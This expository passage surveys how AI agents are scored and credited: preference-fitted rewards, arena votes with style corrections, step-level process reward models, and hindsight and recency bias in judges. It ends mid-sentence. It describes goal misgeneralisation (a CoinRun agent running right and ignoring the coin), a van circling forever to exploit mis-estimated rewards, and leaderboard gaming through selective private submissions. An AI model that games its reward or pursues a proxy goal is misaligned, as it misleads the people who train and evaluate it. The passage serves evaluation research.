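If people judge by regret but a developer fits their answers with the summed-reward formula, the fitted function approximates each action's advantage relative to the best one available, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. The best action scores 0, and any worse action scores below 0 by the expected return it gives up.

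If the estimates are exact, treating them as rewards leaves the best behaviour unchanged, as in Jia and colleagues' result about advantages. An agent also learns faster than it would from the true rewards, because a mistake lowers its score immediately instead of many moves later. But much of the training is unnecessary, since the agent could choose the action with the highest advantage in each situation.

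Errors in the estimates cause the trouble. Suppose the van's best action in each of four neighbouring squares is estimated at +0.1 instead of 0, and these actions take it in a circle. Each lap then earns 0.4, so a van that maximises the sum of its rewards will circle forever and never make the delivery. If every such circuit has a negative total instead, the agent will try to end the episode, even in a task where it should keep going. The preferences can't rule out either error, because adding a constant to every estimate doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length.

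An agent that picks the highest estimate avoids this problem, because adding a constant to every estimate doesn't change which is highest. Knox and colleagues compared the two approaches in 1,080 training runs on small grid games with simulated preferences. Performance differed in only 75, and in 73 of those, the total reward around the most rewarding circuit correctly predicted which approach would do better. They reduced the error by adding steps worth 0 after the end of an episode, which gave the estimates a fixed point. This moved the best actions' scores closer to 0 but didn't fully correct them.

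The analysis may explain why chatbot training has worked well despite a doubtful assumption. Developers have usually fitted a score to people's preferences between single replies, then trained the chatbot to choose high-scoring replies, without counting rewards from later turns. That looks short-sighted if the score is a reward, but if it is an advantage, it already reflects how a reply affects the rest of the conversation, and choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. A developer who added up the same scores over a long task would still face the problem of the circling van.

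### Votes between whole answers

Public chatbot rankings use preferences more simply. On sites called arenas, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous chatbots and votes for one. The Bradley–Terry model then turns the votes into a rating for each chatbot. On the usual scale, a chatbot rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their contests.

A vote covers everything about an answer. The paper *compar:IA* (2026), which describes an arena run by the French government, warns that people may respond to an answer's style, length or speed, and that some may not read both answers carefully. To estimate the effect of style, analysts add it to the model:

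P(A wins) = logistic(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f Δ_f).

Here logistic(x) is 1 / (1 + e^−x), β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, Δ_f is the difference between the two answers in some feature f, such as length, and γ_f is the weight that best fits the votes. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that Arena, the best-known leaderboard, has by default applied a version of this correction since May 2025, adjusting for length, headings, list items and bold text. *MedArena* (2026), which analyses clinicians' votes, also adjusts for whether an answer gives citations.

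Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied a broader correction to 137,293 votes between 116 models in the French arena, leaving out ties. They measured only the text a voter could have seen when voting, which mattered because 11% of the conversations continued after the vote.

The results for bold text show how hard it is to divide credit among features that usually appear together. For each formatting feature, the table shows how much an answer's odds of winning increase when it has one standard deviation more of that feature than its rival.

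| Feature | Considered alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |

The last column uses slightly fewer votes, but that hardly affects the pattern. A feature considered alone gets credit for everything that tends to come with it. Even the final figure for bold text may include credit for something nobody measured, such as how clearly the answer is organised.

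If two answers would otherwise be equally likely to win, an 11% increase in the odds means the bolder one wins 52.6% of the time. A more varied vocabulary was associated with a 16.8% increase in the odds, which would raise an even chance to 53.9%, and greater length with an 8.3% increase. These are small advantages in any one vote. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also found that people preferred longer answers only slightly more often, and that most pairs of answers in its data had similar lengths.

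Small advantages can still move a model a long way in a crowded ranking. After the full correction, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats its answers heavily, fell 48 places. The ratings changed less, and the original and corrected versions had a correlation of 0.93. Even with every measured feature included, the statistical model correctly classified only 64% of the votes it had been fitted to.

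Zilinskas and colleagues compared the length-corrected and uncorrected rankings with external benchmarks and found no evidence that the corrected one measures ability better. They recommend publishing the two side by side. This seems right, because a longer answer may be padded or more complete, and the correction treats both the same way. AIVAT can remove luck without distorting the average because analysts know the odds of each card, but nobody knows how much of the preference for longer answers is a mistake.

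Statistical controls for style also don't correct for how companies choose which models enter the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes companies testing several private versions of a model on Arena and publishing only the one that did best. In a simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions raised the highest score by about 50 points compared with submitting one, and a 50-point lead corresponds to winning 57% of contests. Some of that gain is real if the versions differ in quality, but if they are equally good, it is all luck and would disappear with fresh votes on the chosen version.

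None of these corrections shows how much each decision behind an answer contributed to the vote. About 15,500 of the French votes came after several turns of conversation, and each is a single verdict on all the turns up to that point. If the shop asked customers to choose between two agents' messages about a refund, they would see the tone and the amount, but not which policy each agent had opened.

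### A perfect record that fits two rules

Even when luck plays no part in the results and there is no doubt about what the score rewards, a perfect record may not show what an agent has learned to do. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. Collecting the coin earns the only reward.

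Langosco and colleagues used the game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent on levels where the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. An agent that tries to reach the coin gets full marks on these levels, and so does one that just tries to go right. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It could still avoid the obstacles. They called this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from a failure of ability, where the agent dies or gets stuck on the way.

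More training levels of the same kind wouldn't have revealed the difference, because both rules earn the same reward on all of them. This resembles Zhang's example of card and bank payments, where two different worlds produced identical logs. An investigator has to find or create a situation in which the rules lead to different results.

Even then, a final score can mislead. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent collected the coin in 59% of the test levels. That is weak evidence that the agent was ever trying to get the coin, because a program that chose at random among moves to the right collected it in 55.5% by running into it. The trained agent's behaviour was more informative than its score. In one level it reached the right-hand end without the coin, then jumped up and down forever with the coin behind it.

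The same paper presents an agent called ACE that turns back for the coin in this situation. ACE had continued to learn, without rewards, in levels where the coin was elsewhere. It therefore had evidence that the coin was not always at the wall, which the original agent never had during training.

Varying the training levels also helps. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent ignored the coin less often as the coin's positions in training became more varied, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later showed that a little variation may be enough. When the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a training level, the agent learned to collect it wherever it was in the test levels. With the coin's position varied this way, an agent that ran straight for the wall could miss the coin in training and lose the reward.

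The shop could have the same problem if its refund agent has learned to open whichever policy comes first in the folder. To find out, the shop needs test requests for which the two policies lead to different decisions, with the outdated policy listed first.

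## Whether step scores say more than the outcome already does

Step scores add little to a win rate if they mostly repeat the result. When people labelled the steps of customer-service agents for *AgentProcessBench*, they marked 48% of steps as wrong in failed runs and 8% in successful ones. Knowing that a run had failed was therefore enough to guess that many of its steps were wrong. Part of the gap comes from the labelling rule, under which a step counts as wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake that the agent hasn't corrected.

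Researchers often defend step scores by showing that they match expert opinion. In *ClawTrack* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and human experts scored the same 50 turns on four criteria, and their scores correlated at 0.91. That is good evidence that a model can score steps like an expert, but the experts' scores might themselves add little information beyond the outcome.

Other work shows that solutions with good outcomes sometimes get low process scores. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports low reasoning scores for 66 of 996 mathematical solutions with correct answers. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) rates finished software repairs against a list of criteria, partly to separate runs that had the same result. Random scores would also separate those runs, so differences in score are informative only if they predict something.

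Psychologists call this requirement incremental validity, a term that Lee Sechrest used in 1963. A new measure has it if it improves predictions of something that matters beyond what existing measures already achieve. A developer already has the visible result of each run and its cost, so the value of a step score S is

Δ(S) = m(E | T, C, S) − m(E | T, C).

Here E is the consequence that matters, T is the visible result, C is the cost, and m measures how well the information after the bar predicts E. Suppose the shop wants to know which customers will complain within a month. A step score that drops whenever a refund is wrong will correlate with complaints, but the shop already knows which refunds were wrong. The score helps only if, among refunds with the same result and cost, lower scores go with more complaints.

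Medicine has a related problem with surrogate endpoints, such as blood pressure measured in place of strokes, which take years to occur. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion, under which knowing a patient's treatment should not help us predict the risk of a stroke once we know their blood pressure. If an agent's visible result and cost met the same standard, and nothing else about the run helped to predict the consequence, no step score could improve the prediction.

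### A result that nobody could see

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, studied this question in agents that write software tests. They believed they were the first to measure it, although *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) had set up a similar comparison two months earlier. That paper examined whether measures of a model's capabilities help predict its success once its benchmark score and some features of the task are known.

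In the study by Yan and colleagues, each agent received software with a known bug and had to write a test that would fail because of the bug and pass once somebody fixed it. The agent could read the code and run its test on the faulty version, but it never saw the fix. Three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), produced 1,255 runs on 158 tasks from seven Python projects.

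The visible result was whether the submitted test failed on the faulty code, as it should. It did in 722 runs. But a test can fail for reasons unrelated to the bug, so the researchers used the real fix to compute a hidden endpoint, which required the test to pass with the fix in place, give the same result when repeated, and still fail after an unrelated change to the code. Only 208 runs (16.6% of all runs) met it, all of them among the 722, so the visible result was necessary but far from sufficient.

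A language model with no access to either result then rated each run from 1 to 5 on five criteria, such as whether the agent had reproduced the bug. The average of these ratings was the run's process score. Because the language model rated each run as a whole, the findings apply only indirectly to models that score every step.

The researchers measured predictions by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen run that met the hidden endpoint above a randomly chosen run that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect prediction scores 1. In their main analysis, they made predictions for each project with a statistical model fitted only to the other projects.

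| Judge | AUC of its score alone | Added to result and cost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.642 | +0.014 | −0.011 to +0.050 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.676 | +0.020 | −0.014 to +0.060 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 0.665 | +0.023 | −0.006 to +0.065 |
| Qwen3, 14B, reasoning first | 0.700 | +0.018 | −0.012 to +0.057 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 0.728 | +0.050 | +0.013 to +0.095 |

The result and cost alone gave an AUC of 0.826. Adding the 32B judge raised it to 0.876, which means ranking about 88 in 100 pairs correctly instead of 83. None of the four smaller judges improved the AUC by an amount distinguishable from zero. An interval that excludes zero for one judge and includes it for another doesn't prove that the judges differ, so the researchers also compared them directly. The AUC with the 32B judge was 0.027 to 0.036 higher than with each of the others, and all four intervals excluded zero.

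Judges from Google's Gemma family showed a similar pattern. The 27-billion-parameter model added 0.049, while the 4- and 12-billion-parameter models added 0.003 or less. This fits *ToolPRMBench*, where larger and more capable models were better at scoring tool use. Letting the 14B judge reason before scoring raised the AUC of its score from 0.665 to 0.700, but did not make the score more useful to someone who already had the result and the cost.

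The study included no frontier judge, only open-weight models run on the researchers' own hardware. The results therefore don't show how much Claude Opus 4.8, which graded much like the experts in *ClawTrack*, would have added. It could be well over 0.050. Two projects also supplied 91% of the successful tests used for the endpoint, so the estimates depend heavily on them.

### Can simple counts replace the judge?

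A developer can also count features of the agent's behaviour without a judge. Yan and colleagues recorded how often the agent read files, searched, listed folders, ran tests and issued malformed commands. They also noted whether it had ever run its own test, how long the test was and how many different files it had read. With these eight measures in the baseline, the 32B judge added only 0.020, and the stricter of two intervals ran from −0.001 to +0.048. They conclude that counting recovers most of what the judge contributes.

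Their own figures make that hard to accept.

| What the prediction uses | AUC without the judge | AUC with the 32B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 0.668 | 0.820 |
| Result and cost | 0.826 | 0.876 |
| Result, cost and eight counts | 0.827 | 0.847 |

Adding the counts moved the AUC only from 0.826 to 0.827. If they contained most of the judge's information, it should have moved well towards 0.876. The judge's contribution shrank because predictions that used everything were worse than predictions that left the counts out. The eight extra variables probably picked up patterns that didn't carry over to a new project. Counts are so easy to log that developers may as well keep them, but these results are weak evidence for using them instead of a capable judge.

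### What the judge knows

When the researchers told the 32B judge the visible result, the AUC of its score alone rose from 0.728 to 0.831. When the prediction already included the result and the cost, the informed judge added 0.056 to the AUC and the uninformed one added 0.050. A developer who compared the judges by the AUC of their scores alone would choose the informed one, even though nearly all of its apparent improvement came from information the developer already had.

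Other changes to what the judge saw mattered less. Showing it the real fix raised its AUC by 0.016, which was not distinguishable from zero. Hiding all the tool output, leaving only the agent's own account, made no clear difference to the 32B judge either, though it lowered the 14B judge's AUC by 0.047. The 32B result is a little worrying, since a judge that does as well without the evidence may be relying on the agent's account.

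The score was most useful where the visible result was least informative. It added 0.110 for runs by the weakest agent but only 0.020 and 0.012 for the other two agents, whose hidden results were much easier to predict from their visible results and cost. Among the 722 tests that ran and failed as required, 42% of those with above-median scores met the hidden endpoint, compared with 17% of the rest.

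The researchers also found 46 pairs of runs in which the same agent did the same task with the same visible result, but only one run met the hidden endpoint. The judge scored that run higher in 26 pairs, lower in 9 and the same in 11. The sample is small, but it rules out the possibility that the judge was merely recognising easy tasks.

### Picking answers and finding mistakes

Developers of process reward models have often tested them only by the final outcome. In a best-of-N test, a language model writes N solutions to a problem, the process reward model scores the steps of each, and the solution with the best combined score counts as the answer. Developers then report how often that answer is right.

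Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) showed how misleading this can be in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They are from Alibaba's Qwen team, not the group that built Who&When. They trained process reward models on labels from three sources and tested each model using best-of-8 on seven sets of mathematics problems and using ProcessBench, where the model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a model can't do well by approving everything.

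| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Right answers, best-of-8 | F1 for finding the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's verdicts | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite orders. The human labels covered different problems from the others, but the first two rows used the same solutions and their order still reversed. Differences of a point or less in best-of-8 don't mean much, while the differences in F1 are much larger. All three models also did worse in best-of-8 than taking the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time. A developer who looked only at best-of-8 would have chosen the model that was worst at finding faulty steps.

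Best-of-8 rewards this because models often reach right answers by faulty reasoning. A process reward model that approves such a solution gets credit for picking a right answer, and one that correctly marks it down may lose credit. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, a model trained on an older set of completion-based labels caught 3.8% of the mistakes, while the one trained on human labels caught 38.2%. (Both figures average four sets of problems, and one set had only seven such solutions.)

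*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared seven published process reward models and found almost no relation between how well they judged steps and how well they did in best-of-8, with a rank correlation of −0.05. Seven models is a small sample, and their best-of-8 results were so close that their order may be largely chance, which is also a reason not to use best-of-8 to choose between them.

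A clearer comparison is between two of the Qwen team's largest models, both with 72 billion parameters. One scores only whole solutions, and the other scores steps. In best-of-8 selection, the whole-solution model got 68.9% and the step model got 69.3%. On finding the first mistake, the whole-solution model had an F1 score of 38.9 and the step model 78.3. Scoring steps hardly helped to choose an answer, but it made the model much better at finding where a solution went wrong.

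### A chance of success is not a mark for the step

Completion-based labels are bad at finding mistakes because they measure the chance of eventual success, not whether the step is correct. A wrong step can get a good label because a strong model recovers from it, and correct steps can get bad labels because a weak model makes mistakes later.

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team also looked at which step gets the lowest score from process reward models. In four published models, it was the final step in more than 40% of responses. When the selection rule takes the minimum or multiplies the scores, the lowest score largely determines which solution is chosen, so these models were often selecting by the final answer. The team thinks developers caused this drift towards judging the final answer by optimising for best-of-N.

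A low score on the last step may only reflect an accurate prediction that the episode will fail. In the failed headphone refund, the agent's probability of success after each step was 0.20, 0.20, 0.05 and 0. It was lowest after the payment, although the agent did most of the damage when it opened the outdated policy. The step with the lowest probability is therefore not necessarily the worst decision.

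The two kinds of score should be combined differently. Multiplying scores is reasonable if each is the chance that a step is correct. Success probabilities shouldn't be multiplied, because the last one already takes account of everything before it. In the lucky refund, they were 0.20, 0.20, 0.95 and 1, and their product is only 0.038 even though the run passed. In the Qwen team's tests, models trained on completions did best when only the last step's score was used, while those trained on human labels or a language model's verdicts did better with the product or the minimum.

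Surprisingly, the cruder rule of labelling a step good if any of eight completions succeeds worked better than requiring more successes. This is probably because most completions fail on hard problems even when they start from a correct step, so a stricter rule marks many correct steps as wrong.

### What later corrections have achieved

To fix this, the Qwen team kept only the solutions where the completions and a language model placed the first mistake at the same point. In one experiment this removed about 60% of the data, yet the resulting model was much better at finding mistakes than one trained on all the completion-based labels. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on a larger filtered set, reached an F1 of 73.5 and scored 67.6% in best-of-8, finally beating selection of the most common answer.

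*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) corrects for the ability of the model that writes the completions. It divides the model's success rate after a step by its success rate on the whole problem and caps the result at 1, so a correct step on a hard problem no longer gets a low score just because the model usually fails on that problem. It applies this correction only near the first apparent mistake. Its F1 was 59.1, compared with 56.5 for human labels, but the advantage came mostly from school-level problems. On one set of olympiad problems, human labels scored higher, at 50.7 to 45.9.

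*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with the confusion between success and correctness. It found that completion-based labels matched human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps, even when stronger models wrote the completions. In its method, a language model reads each successful completion and rejects it as evidence for a step if the completion later corrects that step. So if the refund agent passes only because it notices the date and goes back for the current policy, that success no longer counts in favour of opening the outdated policy.

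This raised the F1 for finding mistakes from 30.4 to 44.3. Xie and colleagues then retrained the model several times, replacing any label it strongly disagreed with, and reached 57.4. The same changes raised best-of-8 accuracy from 71.5% to 75.9%, which is almost no advantage over choosing the most common answer, which was right 75.8% of the time.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, did without completions altogether. (This is not the Jia who co-wrote the theorem about totals.) Their model estimates, for each step t, the probability p_t that the solution contains a mistake by then. It combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution,

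P(wrong) = Σ w_t p_t, with w_t proportional to e^(p_t/α),

and training compares that prediction with the final answer. The weights favour the most suspicious steps, and a smaller α makes them do so more strongly. If three estimates are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, their plain average is 0.37, but the formula gives 0.52 with α = 1 and 0.87 with α = 0.2.

The method reached an F1 of 40.2, compared with 27.8 for completion-based labels on the same solutions. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that it still did worse than models trained on human labels, and that it still makes mistakes when faulty reasoning leads to a right answer. A simpler version that used only the highest estimate failed completely. Its model learned to score the final step and gave meaningless values to all the others, since the complete solution is enough to predict whether the answer is right.

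Most steps in human-labelled data are correct, even in wrong solutions. In the labels that OpenAI collected for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of solutions are. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), this imbalance teaches models to approve too many steps. The Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter model, one of the best available, approved 69.3% of the wrong steps in a test. Training it to prefer a correct step to a wrong one in the same place cut this to 47.1%, but raised the share of correct steps it rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%.

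Agrawal and colleagues argue that this is a good trade, because wrong approvals limit what best-of-N can achieve. Suppose a scorer approves every right solution and a share a of wrong ones, and p is the share of candidates that are right. However many candidates it sees, the solution it picks is right with probability at most

p / (p + (1 − p)a).

If half the candidates are right, the limit is 59% when a is 0.69 and 68% when a is 0.47. Rejecting right solutions only means the scorer needs more candidates. A small model trained with the corrected model as its reward improved from 31.2% to 42.5% on school-level problems but fell from 5.0% to 4.0% on olympiad problems.

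Researchers have also become more explicit about what their scores mean. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the step score as a chance of success and treats the number of successful completions as a noisy sample of it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines it as correctness and notes that other work uses the same name for predictions of success. But nearly all the progress in finding mistakes comes from mathematics, where a step is usually right or wrong. Yan and colleagues didn't test a trained process reward model, so their results don't show whether these better labels would improve predictions about agents.

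### When a step score is worth paying for

The judges in Yan and colleagues' study read about 2,000 tokens per call and wrote about 130, which is little compared with what most agents' runs use. Whether the score is worth even that depends on how it will be used. If a team discards the worst-looking half of the runs, ranking them by result and cost alone keeps 93.3% of the 208 good tests. Adding the 32B judge's score keeps 97.1%, so the team loses about 6 good tests instead of 14. The score also gave an early warning, improving predictions by 0.061 after only four of the agent's fourteen permitted actions. But it gained just 0.006 when used to choose among several runs of the same task, and almost nothing when used to decide whether to retry.

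Step scores are most likely to be worth using when people need to decide which runs to inspect and many runs with the same visible result differ in ways that matter. The shop's skipped identity check is such a case, but a program can find it in the log, so the shop needs a judge only for questions that no program can settle. A score trained on correctness can be valuable for locating mistakes even if it never improves the choice of answer.

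Anyone who publishes a step score should name the judge, because using a different judge on identical runs changed the added value from 0.014 to 0.050. They should also say whether the judge knew the result, and report both the score's accuracy alone and its improvement over the result and cost. Readers need to know whether the score is a chance of success or a verdict on the step, since that determines how to combine the scores and what a low one means. The report should also explain how the scores were combined. When Yan and colleagues used the 32B judge's own overall mark out of 100 instead of the average of its five ratings, the added value fell from 0.050 to 0.030, although the judge gave both in the same reply.

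## Why blame and credit land on the last action

The last action of a run often gets more credit or blame than it deserves because it comes right before the result. The Qwen team found that several process reward models tended to score the final step lowest. In the failed refund, the payment looks like the obvious cause, but the agent had already lost nearly all its chance of success by then.

Credit can shift to the last actions for at least three unrelated reasons. Some training rules give recent actions more weight. A judge who has read the ending may rate a step by what came after it. And the people who build tests sometimes label the last step as the mistake, so any method that blames the last step scores well. A developer needs to know which reason applies, because changing a training rule won't fix a badly labelled test.

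### Training rules that fade with distance

Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its value with every step of delay, so a reward 20 steps after an action is worth 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of an immediate one. Discounting is part of the goal, so a quick success is worth more than a slow one no matter how much data is collected.

An eligibility trace belongs to the learning method instead. The learner keeps a marker for each recent action and multiplies every marker by γλ at each new step, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. When events turn out better or worse than the critic predicted, the learner adjusts each action in proportion to its marker. An action taken k steps before the surprise therefore gets the weight

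(γλ)^k.

| Steps before the surprise | Weight at 0.9 per step | Weight at 0.99 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |

At 0.9 per step, the last ten actions of a 100-step run share 65% of the total weight.

How much harm this does depends on the critic, because a surprise occurs wherever the critic's prediction changes. We can compare two critics on the failed refund, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.9. One is untrained and predicts a 0.60 probability of success until the payment fails. The other predicts the true probability after every step. Each action's credit is the sum of the surprises from that step onwards, with each surprise multiplied by 0.9 for every step between it and the action.

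| Step | Credit with the untrained critic | Credit with the accurate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Open the outdated policy | −0.44 | −0.56 |
| Look up the order | −0.49 | −0.18 |
| Compute the amount | −0.54 | −0.20 |
| Issue the refund | −0.60 | −0.05 |

With the untrained critic, the whole surprise comes at the payment, so the payment gets the most blame and the policy gets the least. With the accurate critic, the biggest drop comes when the agent opens the outdated policy, so that step gets most of the blame. The harmless lookup still gets −0.18 because the trace passes some of the later losses back to it; with λ = 0 it would get nothing. Recency is therefore mainly a danger early in training and on long tasks where the agent succeeds too rarely for the critic to learn much.

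A developer can test for it by making the agent wait 20 steps after opening the policy, where the waiting can't affect the result. Opening the outdated policy does as much damage as before, but with the untrained critic, the credit for opening it shrinks from −0.44 to −0.05. With the accurate critic, it stays at −0.40 or below. If adding idle steps after a decision shrinks its credit, the training rule is responsible.

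There are still good reasons to give earlier actions less credit. The more time passes after an action, the more other events affect the result, so distant results are noisy evidence about any one action. Daley, Machado and White (2024), in *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*, proved that methods which give more weight to recent experience converge to the correct predictions, do so fairly quickly, and keep the worst-case variance bounded. They also constructed a simple problem in which a method that breaks this pattern never converges. These results are about learning accurate predictions from many runs, and they don't imply that the last action is the most likely cause of the result in any particular run.

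The best-known attempt to remove the delay is RUDDER (Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2018). It trains a recurrent neural network to predict a run's total reward at each step, then rewards each step with the change in that prediction. The total for the run stays the same, so the best behaviour does too, but the reward arrives when the predicted total changes. With an accurate network, the refund agent would receive −0.40 as soon as it opened the outdated policy, whether the payment came 3 steps later or 300.

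The network first needs examples of success to become accurate. Align-RUDDER (2020), a follow-up, reported that on complex tasks the original method struggles to find high-reward runs by exploring, and that its network learns poorly from a handful of demonstrations. The network also learns what predicts success, which may differ from what causes it. In the example of card and bank payments, every run passed, so the network would have no difference in outcome to learn from. He and colleagues accept that credit built from later information can suit training, but deny that it measures what a step caused in a single run.

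None of this applies to GRPO, which gives every token of a run the same advantage. An agent trained that way may still focus too much on its last action, but the cause must be something else, such as how the judge assessed the run.

### Judges who know how it ended

Suppose an auditor wants to know how much damage the outdated policy did. Over many runs, the agent succeeds 20% of the time after opening the outdated policy and 70% of the time after opening the current one. Among failed runs, the success rate is zero whichever policy the agent opened, so an auditor who studies only failures can't make this comparison. The auditor has to decide what to blame some other way, and can easily settle on the step where the wrong amount first appears.

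Statisticians have long warned that adjusting for a consequence of a treatment distorts the estimate of the treatment's effect. He et al. argue that a full-trace judge, a language model that assigns blame after reading the whole run, routinely makes this mistake because the later steps are partly consequences of the step it is rating. Before running their experiment, they recorded a prediction that this would shift blame later by 15% to 30% of the run's length.

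In each of 70 runs, a coding agent had to find the files that a bug fix would change. GPT-5.5 judged each run twice under the same instructions, once with only the first 60% of the steps and no result, and once with all the steps and the result. When it saw everything, it chose a later step in 59 runs, the same step in 10 and an earlier step in one. On average, its choice moved from 21% of the way through the run to 75%.

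Some of that shift comes from the design, because a judge who sees only the first 60% of a run can't name a later step. If the judge had picked visible steps at random, its average choice would have been 30% of the way through the run in that version and 50% in the full one, a shift of 0.20 without any hindsight. The measured shift is well over twice as large, so the design probably doesn't explain all of it. But if the most important step in a run really did come late, a judge who couldn't see it had to name an earlier one. The two versions also differ in whether the judge knew the result, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the later steps from the effect of knowing the result. Asking about the same early steps in both versions would be a cleaner test.

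The original design had a worse flaw, because the researchers had planned to cut each log just before the step they had estimated to be the cause. That would have produced a later shift no matter what the judge did. They noticed this when they wrote down what result would count against them, and they cut every log at 60% instead.

The shift also appeared with other judges. On 23 runs that all three models assessed, it was 0.534 for GPT-5.5, 0.435 for Qwen3.6-plus and 0.394 for Qwen3-coder-plus. The shift is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one model, although 23 runs are too few to show whether the judges differ from each other.

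The experiment shows that the verdict changes, but not that the earlier verdict was right. A judge who has to stop at 60% may blame an early search only because nothing worse has happened yet. The researchers couldn't establish from their replays which step mattered.

The full-trace judge chose the very last step in only 17% of runs. Steps that opened or revealed one of the files to be changed made up 41% of all steps but 90% of its choices, and it favoured the later ones. Since the agent had succeeded in 51 of the 70 runs, the judge was often assigning credit, and the step that turns up the right file is a natural place to put it, though the search that led there may deserve more. The preference for such steps was less general than the shift, as Qwen3.6-plus showed no clear sign of it.

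Hiding everything that came later can also hide facts that were already true when the agent acted. For instance, a customer's later complaint may show that the refund policy was out of date, and a judge who hasn't read the complaint may not realise that the agent opened the wrong document. It would make sense to give the judge such facts separately and still withhold the result until it has rated the decision.

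### Labels that sit at the end

Researchers usually measure a judge by how often it names the step that a benchmark has labelled as the mistake. If most of the labelled steps are at the end of an episode, a judge that always blames the last step will score highly.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service runs from τ-bench that failed without any error message. They distinguish harmful actions, where the agent changes the database in a way that makes the correct final state unreachable, from omissions, where the agent stops while the goal is still reachable, often by politely handing the customer over to a human. The decisive step is obvious for a harmful action but not for an omission, so by convention the label for an omission goes where the agent gave up, at or near the end of the run.

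On the three sets of runs by Llama models, where most failures were omissions, a rule that always picked the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. The table compares this rule with a method that read the run, using either the agent's internal activations or a language-model judge.

| Agent and setting | Failures | Always the last step | A method that read the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, shop | 110 | 96% | 12% |
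| Llama 8B, airline | 34 | 88% | 53% |
| Llama 70B, airline | 39 | 67% | 31% |
| Gemma 27B, airline | 27 | 41% | 44% |
| Qwen 7B, airline | 47 | 15% | 32% |

The rule did badly on Qwen's runs because 15 of Qwen's 47 failures were harmful actions, and the labels for those fell on earlier steps. Short runs also helped the rule. Of the smaller Llama model's 34 airline failures, 14 consisted of a single action, so the last step was the only step.

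The researchers rebuilt the database after every step of each failed run and checked whether the correct remaining changes could still produce the right final state. This replay verified a step as decisive if success was possible before it but not after it. In a larger collection of 596 failures, they found such a step in 66, or 11%. The share was 36% for the airline and 2% for the shop. They then tested rules that pick the decisive step only by its position in the run, using 38 failures with a verified step. The best rule was right 44% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 42.5% of the time, a high rate because many of the runs are very short. On average, the verified steps came 42% of the way through the run.

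The test behind the 11% finds only steps after which success was impossible, so it misses steps that made success unlikely but still possible. It would not flag the step where the refund agent opened the outdated policy, because the agent could still go back and open the current one. Many of the other 530 failures may therefore contain a serious mistake that this kind of replay can't detect. The share also depends heavily on the setting. It was 87% for the telecom tasks in a successor to τ-bench, and 8% or 52% for agents repairing software, depending on how the researchers defined a successful repair.

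Placing the label where the agent gives up is defensible. If an agent hands a customer over when it could have changed the booking itself, the hand-over is a mistake that a developer would want to know about. But a judge can then match the label without understanding the run, and a judge that does understand it may be marked wrong for using a different definition of the decisive step. When GPT-4o judged the larger Llama model's airline failures, it blamed one of the first two steps in 18 of the 32 longer runs and matched the label in only 6. It was apparently looking for the origin of the failure.

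Naagarajan and Streif tested this explanation with another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, by telling it that the decisive step of an omission is the point where the agent gives up. Its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on the smaller model's runs and from 5% to 31% on the larger one's. Its average choice moved later by 0.40 and 0.45 of the run's length, not much less than GPT-5.5's shift when it could see the later steps. These judges saw the whole run but still tended to blame early steps until their instructions changed. Seeing the ending may move a verdict later, but whether the verdict ends up too late depends a great deal on how the judge interprets the question.

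### Subtracting what position alone can do

The proposed correction is simple. Score three rules that never read the run, which always name the first, the middle or the last step. Then subtract the best rule's accuracy from the method's:

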